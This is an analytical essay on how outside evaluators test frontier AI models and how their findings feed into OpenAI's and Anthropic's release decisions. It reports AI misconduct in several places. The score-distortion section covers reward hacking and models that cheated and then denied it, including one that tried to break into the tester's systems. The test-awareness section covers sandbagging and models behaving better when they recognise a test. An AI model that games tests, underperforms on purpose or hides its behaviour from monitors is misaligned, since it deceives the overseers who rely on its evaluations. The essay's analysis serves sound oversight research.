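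METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates its intervals by re-estimating the horizon on many random samples of its tasks, so a wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks were in the set (METR, 2026).

If a company had set a threshold at a horizon of four hours, Mythos Preview would have crossed it, because the whole interval lies above four hours. With a threshold of 24 hours, the interval would leave the question open. The model would seem to be well short of a 100-hour threshold, but this conclusion is much weaker than the one about four hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are "unstable and less meaningful", as quoted by The Decoder, because that set of tasks contained too few long ones. The lower end of the interval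 is therefore better evidence than the upper end, so the estimate is more useful for showing that a model has crossed a threshold than for showing that it hasn't.

No company has a threshold in that form. Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns replacing its research staff or doubling the pace of progress, and the gap between that and a time horizon is large:

- METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work.
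- Some tasks are worth handing over only to a system that succeeds 98% of the time or more.
- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.
- To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, one would need to know how long people spend instructing the model and checking its work.

The interval includes none of this uncertainty. It also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption and found intervals 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, which is how long horizons take to double as new generations of models appear, changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving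 than of whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Even the distance to a threshold is hard to judge from an AI system's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

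The forecasting blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the true horizon of Mythos Preview probably exceeded 40 hours, because the model completed two of the three AI research tasks in Anthropic's own tests that were longer than 40 hours. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from 9% to 99%.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models pass nearly everything in it. In January 2026, METR released an expanded set of tasks, which it later used for Mythos Preview, and acknowledged that the set already had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). When a model fails tasks chosen to be easier than the real one, that is evidence that it is below the threshold. Once the model passes them, that evidence is gone, but passing does not show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the real task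 is harder. A company can therefore know less about where its model stands than it did two years earlier.

In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out its AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had become difficult and subjective. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage. It had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold determination alone. This was sensible, since the company could no longer make that determination with confidence. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold either, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

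Evaluators can respond by writing harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports METR's updated measurements of public models, which include tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result is better evidence than a time horizon against the idea that a model could replace a whole research staff, because designing evaluations is part of that staff's work. As with any failure, the strength of the evidence depends on how well the testers brought out the models' best work.

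A related problem in biology is that companies can run a hard test without saying in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on demanding research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model tested. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without a stated number, outsiders who can check the measurements still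 can't check the conclusion Anthropic drew from them.

### Acting without proof

When a company can neither show nor rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can make a precautionary determination and apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as its first product with High biological capability. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

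If a company adds filters that turn out to be unnecessary, it has used some computing power and frustrated some legitimate biologists. If it leaves them out and the model is dangerous, people may die, so even a modest probability of danger justifies the filters. A "High" label or an ASL-3 activation is therefore poor evidence that a model is dangerous, because it may mean only that the tests could no longer rule out danger.

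Companies find it harder to keep acting as a precaution when the response is more expensive. A filter costs little compared with halting development of a company's best model, so a company facing a halt has a strong reason to ask first for proof that the threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic's AI research threshold now illustrates this difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with some uncertainty. The threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate is almost exactly at the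 threshold and the interval extends well above and below it.

Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then determined that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. Mowshowitz objected to that determination. Nobody can prove from these numbers whether the pace has doubled, so the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted doubtful cases as crossing the threshold, so an estimate like this would have been enough. The current policy has no such rule.

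### What can distort a score

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to begin by stating what kind of claim they are testing. The claim may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Each requires a different "harness", OpenAI's word for the tools, memory and instructions that surround a model during a task. To compare models fairly, evaluators should use the same harness for each model or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To find the most a model can do, they should give it the strongest harness that a capable user would have. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of a standardised comparison, which is a further reason not to read the figure for Mythos Preview as the most it can do.

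The playbook also lists ways in which a score can mislead:

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut, without doing the task | Too high |
| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training or finds them online | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines the task | Too low |
| Broken problems | Files are missing or the scoring is unfair | Too low, unless the fault opens a shortcut |
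| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does badly | Too low |

A score that is too low can lead a company to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold when it has. Adding unnecessary safeguards, which can happen when a score is too high, is a less serious mistake.

These corrections can be large. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The estimate thus depended on the reviewers' decisions as well as the model's performance, so a reader needs to know which successes they disqualified and why.

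Cheating of this kind is common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its detected rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The test could not measure the intended skill, but it did reveal something about the model that nobody had set out to measure.

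OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool. But most of its advice on elicitation would raise capability scores, and higher scores lead to more safeguards. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, though it can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Evaluators look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but that evidence may become less dependable. Monitors rely partly on the same written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

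The danger in testing for capability thresholds is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by indicating to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove the capability. The model still answered nearly every question correctly. Its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore reassuring about GPT-5.5 under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect that someone was checking for sandbagging.

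Test awareness is a bigger problem for evidence about a model's propensities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold relies partly on such evidence. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to a warning or a restriction during a long task. The models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

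By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one sentence about testing made a model behave better. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. When the instructions began by describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the model would look much more honest than it is in a safety test that it recognises.

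Evaluators therefore have to measure how awareness of being tested affects each model's behavior. They cannot correct for it by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has done only part of this for Mythos 5.2. The company examined the model's internal workings and found that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no indication of whether this made those choices better or worse.

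## Where does outside evidence enter the release decision?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, outside findings can reach decision-makers at several stages, but the company usually chooses whether to ask for any. No outside evaluator can stop a release at either company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

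These rules come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

### OpenAI's procedure

Outsiders can have some influence before OpenAI tests anything. When OpenAI works out which capabilities could cause severe harm, it takes in feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior people from across the company, approves the resulting threat models.

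Each model the framework covers then goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not require outside evidence at this step.

The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or tests by third-party evaluators. OpenAI promises to work with outside testers only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. The framework therefore calls for outside testing mainly when the company's own tests have already given cause for concern, although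 outside testing is most useful when those tests have missed a dangerous capability. OpenAI has given outside teams early access to models since GPT-4, but largely by choice.

When a model reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI will have outsiders attack the safeguards if it decides the release warrants this and "if high quality third-party testing is available".

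The Safety Advisory Group also "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives. It must include any opinion it gets in its analysis. This is the framework's firmest commitment on outside evidence about a model, but it applies only if the group asks for an opinion. OpenAI adds that the opinion is one part of the evidence and that a specialist in a field such as biological risk may not be an expert in AI.

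The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release. It aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. It can reject the group's recommendations and accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

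The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. No clause requires an evaluator's findings to go directly to the committee, so its members may have to rely on management to tell them about a worrying result.

For models at the High level, OpenAI makes one outside check compulsory. Outside auditors must regularly validate its security controls. The audits show how well OpenAI protects its systems, including the model's weights, but not what the model can do.

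### Three kinds of outside work at OpenAI

The framework gives little detail about what outsiders do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. Each can serve one or more of the purposes that the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes: confirming the company's findings, testing their robustness, or supplementing its work.

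In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to assess a capability. For GPT-5, such teams studied how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or deceived, and how well it could plan laboratory work and hack. These evaluations test the robustness of OpenAI's results where OpenAI has studied the same capability, and supplement its work where it has not.

In a methodology review, outside organisations check whether a company's own experiment supports its conclusion. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could train such a model further, so OpenAI did so itself, trying to bring it up to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Few outside organisations have the computing infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside organisations to check it instead.

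Over several weeks, the reviewers received records of the model's attempts and details of the training, and recommended changes. OpenAI altered the final training process in response. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. However, the reviewers were judging experiments that OpenAI had designed and run. This kind of review can find flaws in an experiment more easily than it can find dangers that the experiment could not reveal.

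OpenAI had a panel of specialists probe versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request, however harmful. The specialists tried their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. This supplements automated tests with practical knowledge of where laboratory work goes wrong. But an expert's estimate of how much a novice would gain is much weaker evidence of uplift than a trial with actual novices.

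OpenAI added another route in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company.

### Anthropic's procedure

Most of Anthropic's rules about outside evidence apply to its Risk Reports rather than to individual releases. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but this analysis does not have to go through the external review process. A model can therefore be on sale for months before an outsider reviews a Risk Report that covers it.

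Anthropic's own experts write the report, which must include test results from outside parties "as appropriate". Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. Anthropic says it will usually also ask trusted outsiders with relevant expertise for feedback, but this is not a requirement.

The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, along with the internal feedback and "any available external feedback". They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to deploy or develop. After they approve the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decisions and the internal feedback. The policy does not mention sharing the external feedback with either body. This may be loose drafting, but as written the policy does not guarantee that the trustees will see an outsider's objection.

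The order changes when Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports in version 3.0 for improving transparency but pointed out that they still relied largely on the company's own reporting. External review is supposed to reduce that reliance.

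### When external review is compulsory

Anthropic says it will work towards comprehensive, public external review of its Risk Reports, and calls the practice an experiment. It must complete a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so no level of ability to help make biological weapons makes review compulsory. A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, and readers therefore could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Any of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

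The redaction condition makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a report that contains all the important evidence. It may also be easy to meet. When METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic in October 2026, it could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A Risk Report on the same subject would probably need similar redactions. Whether review is compulsory would then depend on the capability condition, which Anthropic itself assesses.

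Anthropic's close judgment in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the AI research threshold therefore also meant that the model did not trigger a compulsory review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, from the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company had activated part of its policy. If that part was the AI research threshold, the capability condition is now met.

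The narrower rule on external review applies even though the policy's table of thresholds omits the condition about redactions. The table lists Risk Reports with external review among Anthropic's plans for a model that crosses the AI research threshold, but a footnote says that this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange it regardless of what the models can do or how little the company has redacted. The Trust could, for instance, ask for a review of the biology section alone. According to Anthropic's update log, Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, allowed the Trust to request these reviews, required its approval for Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings.

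These powers are useful because the trustees are outside the company's management. But the Trust can only turn down a reviewer and has no stated right to appoint one. The review it requests may also be private, and Anthropic does not have to follow the reviewer's advice.

### What reviewers see and publish

Anthropic chooses reviewers in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous capabilities and must understand how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They should also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic says a review team's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

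A reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. These rules allow friendships and allow a reviewing organisation to earn much of its income from AI companies.

Reviewers see far more of a Risk Report than the public does. Anthropic may redact their copy only where it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, so material that is merely sensitive stays in. Each section must go to at least one reviewer, but since version 3.4 Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. This lets a biologist review the biology sections, but it could also mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument.

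Anthropic asks each reviewer for a public written report on:

- whether the Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks;
- how strong its reasoning is;
- where the reviewer disagrees with its main claims, and why;
- what else would reduce the risks;
- whether Anthropic's redactions are justified, and whether they hide anything that matters to the reviewer's disagreements.

Reviewers must keep confidential information secret. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

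Timing is the weakest part of the process. Anthropic has a week after submitting a report to the board and the Trust to share it with reviewers, and it asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. Their comments may therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, a compulsory review mostly informs the public and the company's next decision.

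### Compulsory and optional routes

The table compares these routes and classifies them by the Frontier Model Forum's three purposes. "Who weighs it" refers to the people inside the company who may accept the finding or set it aside.

| Outside evidence | When the company must seek it | Who weighs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: capability tests | If OpenAI thinks the release warrants them and they are available and feasible | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Test robustness or supplement |
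| OpenAI: attacks on safeguards | If OpenAI thinks the release warrants them and good testers are available | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Test robustness |
| OpenAI: expert opinion | Never, but the Safety Advisory Group must consider any opinion it has obtained | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Confirm or supplement |
| OpenAI: security audits | Regularly, for High models | Leadership | Confirm |
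| Anthropic: outside tests | "As appropriate" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Test robustness or supplement |
| Anthropic: feedback on a draft Risk Report | Never, though it is usual | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Confirm |
| Anthropic: external review | For a highly capable model and a significantly redacted report, or at the Trust's request | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk is important | Confirm |
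| Anthropic: procedural review | About once a year | Not specified | Confirm |

The last row refers to a third-party check on whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. The check does not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

All the firm requirements in the table are for confirming something the company has already done or written. Outsiders test the model with their own methods only if the company judges it worthwhile, even though these tests are the most likely to uncover an ability the company missed.

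### A warning ten days before launch

A hypothetical company plans to release a model, Heron, on 30 June. It has found that Heron can help novices make known biological weapons, and has added safeguards. Its own tests suggest that Heron cannot do the work of a specialist in designing new ones. On 20 June, an outside evaluator reports that Heron, when given better tools, solved several design problems that normally require such a specialist.

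At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group must review all relevant material for each release, which should include the evaluator's report. The group could determine that Heron has reached the Critical threshold, ask for a deep dive, or conclude that the new result doesn't change its assessment. The chair can handle the matter urgently, but the framework doesn't set a deadline or require the launch to wait while the group investigates.

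If OpenAI determines that Heron is at the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level, and it cannot release Heron until those safeguards are sufficient. If it determines that Heron is not at that level, it can launch on 30 June with the existing safeguards. The release decision therefore depends on a judgment the company makes under pressure about a result it has just received.

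OpenAI's duty is clearer if the evaluator reports that the safeguards fail. The company has promised that if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't say that the launch must wait for this review, either.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide how to respond to the report. Under the policy, Anthropic must put significant effort into investigating the case for risk when it writes Risk Reports, but the policy sets no required response to a warning that arrives shortly before a release. If Anthropic accepts the finding, it must take the steps it promised at the threshold for new weapons, mainly applying its ASL-3 protections more widely, but it does not have to delay the launch.

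If Heron is significantly more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, Anthropic must publish an analysis of Heron's risks when it releases the model. The analysis need not involve an external reviewer, because a biological finding does not make Heron "highly capable". The Trust could request a review of the next Risk Report. But even if a suitable report were ready and a reviewer received it on 20 June, the 30-day comment period would end on 20 July, nearly three weeks after the launch.

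Neither policy requires the company to answer the evaluator. Employees' concerns have more formal protection than evaluators' concerns. Both companies promise to investigate when employees report that the company has broken its own policy, and Anthropic also promises to protect those employees from retaliation. These channels would not help much in Heron's case, since a company can follow its policy and still disregard the evaluator.

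The evaluator may not be free to warn the public either. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anthropic's policy guarantees more freedom to reviewers of its Risk Reports, but not to organisations that test a model before release.

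### Should an outsider have a veto?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to having an outside veto, because it can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the Trust is part of the company's governance, not an evaluator. Management also has some control over whether this power applies, because it writes the argument and can avoid relying heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI gives no outside body comparable power.

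The main reason to give an evaluator a veto is that somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, and a chief executive has commercial reasons to decide them in favour of release. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic's policy relies mostly on the company's willingness to hold models back.

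In an earlier essay, Amodei compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked" by the company. SE Gyges is right about formal authority, since METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical assessment, which may well influence a company that wants a reputation for safety.

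Anthropic favours giving third parties something close to a veto across the industry. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and "determine which" of the developers' safety arguments "are adequate". This would be a veto if a developer could not go ahead without an adequate argument. Anthropic has not offered its own reviewers this role in the meantime.

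One objection to giving outside evaluators authority over model releases is that they are not ready for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. SE Gyges considers METR too small and too closely connected to Anthropic's staff to be a real check. This is a criticism of relying on METR now, but it is also a reason not to let METR alone decide which models the public can use.

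Evaluators also make mistakes, and the more of them that hold a veto, the more safe models will be blocked. Suppose five organisations each have a veto and each wrongly objects to 5% of safe models. If their errors are independent, at least one will object to about 23% of safe models (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring several evaluators to object before a release is blocked would stop fewer safe models, but also fewer dangerous ones.

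Delay also sets a company back against its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can wait for weeks when it wants to, and how much a competitor would gain if an evaluator could impose such a wait on only one company.

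A veto over public release would also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, which testing the final checkpoint could not have caught because the problem arose much earlier in development. To prevent something like that, an evaluator would need the power to stop training or internal use, which would intrude much more on the company's business.

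The most serious problem with a voluntary veto is that the developer would choose who held it. It could pick a lenient evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees, or end the arrangement after the first refusal. Evaluators might also object less often to keep their access. To survive a real disagreement, a veto would need to be legally binding and cover competing developers too.

A duty to respond would be much easier to introduce. The company could promise to answer any serious outside warning in writing before launch, send both the warning and the answer to the board, and let the evaluator publish its conclusion once the model is out. OpenAI listed the recommendations it rejected from the gpt-oss reviews and explained why, which shows that part of this is already practical. In Heron's case, the company could still launch on 30 June, but its leaders would first have to sign a written reason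 for disregarding the warning.

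## What access, time and information do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators usually get a few days to three weeks with a new model before its release. They can give it tasks and read its answers, sometimes with its safety filters switched off. They can rarely train it further, and much of what they know about its development comes from the company's own statements. These conditions matter most when an evaluator wants to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

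### What an evaluator needs

Outside evaluators can have trouble getting even the right checkpoint. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told it to treat the second as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a first draft of its report on 14 November, only two days after the warning. The whole evaluation took two weeks.

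Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a model can still refuse when its filters are off. An evaluator therefore also needs a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. In June 2026, for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without some of the usual restrictions.

To check for sandbagging, evaluators need to see the model's reasoning as well as its answers. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff read 30, and an AI monitor screened the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would probably miss some real ones. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

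Evaluators can better estimate the most a model can do if they can train it further. They could then train away its refusals or teach it the skills a task requires, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI did not allow this when ARC tested GPT-4 in 2023, and evaluators still rarely get to do it.

Long tasks also use a lot of compute. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included 385 runs on its longer tasks, each with a budget of 32 million tokens, or up to 12 billion in total. A company that limits how fast an evaluator can query the model therefore limits how many attempts the evaluator can make in two weeks.

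Finally, some facts are available only from the developer. METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI answered, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

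METR assumed these answers were true without verifying them. Its conclusion that the model posed little risk therefore depends partly on OpenAI's honesty and on whether the employees who answered knew everything relevant. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considered its own main measurement unreliable. It judged the model below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI provided.

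### A taxonomy of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and from time. They distinguish four depths of access to the model:

- **None before release:** evaluators can test only the commercial product, whose filters and usage limits may hide what the model can do.
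- **Black-box:** evaluators send requests and read the outputs. This can include checkpoints from different points in training, helpful-only versions, the raw reasoning and the ability to switch off filters.
- **Grey-box:** evaluators can also train the model on their own data, change how it selects each token, see the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens, observe some of its internal activity and see how the filters respond.
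- **White-box:** evaluators can read and change all the model's internal activity, train it towards any objective they specify, and inspect the filters directly.

Deeper access, such as seeing token probabilities, can save evaluators time. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer to a question 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 30 times has about a three-in-four chance of never seeing the correct answer. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 1% from a single query. Token probabilities help much less with a task that takes hours, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what the model's tools return.

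Charnock and colleagues divide information into four types, each with three levels of disclosure. Each level adds to the one before. The table gives their main examples.

| Information about | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmless and dangerous uses; intended behaviour | Proportion of such dual-use data, and how much got past the filters | Detailed composition; how the company collected, generated and filtered the data |
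| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public tool settings; sampling settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of measures and known weaknesses | Design, thresholds and measured performance of filters | Direct access to filters; safety training data; rules for employees' access |

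Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days, or four working weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

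The paper combines the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. It matches them to the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", though the code does not define access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning and control of filters | Mostly minimal, with more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | The model has an obvious ability or weakness; basic assurance about a minor update or low-risk model |
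| AL2 | Adds training on custom data, sampling controls, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds deployment settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper limit on ability; safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Adds full internal activity, custom training objectives and full access to filters | Adds detailed data composition, full test reports and internal access rules | More than 20 business days | The strongest case that an ability is absent, or that the company's own results are right |

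AL1 can be enough to show that a model is able to do something dangerous. The higher levels matter more when the model fails to do it, because the evaluator then has to rule out poor elicitation and sandbagging as the cause.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 may suit releases that depend on the results of the evaluation. A release often depends on them when a company is deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Yet as of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights. They consider companies clearly able to provide AL2.

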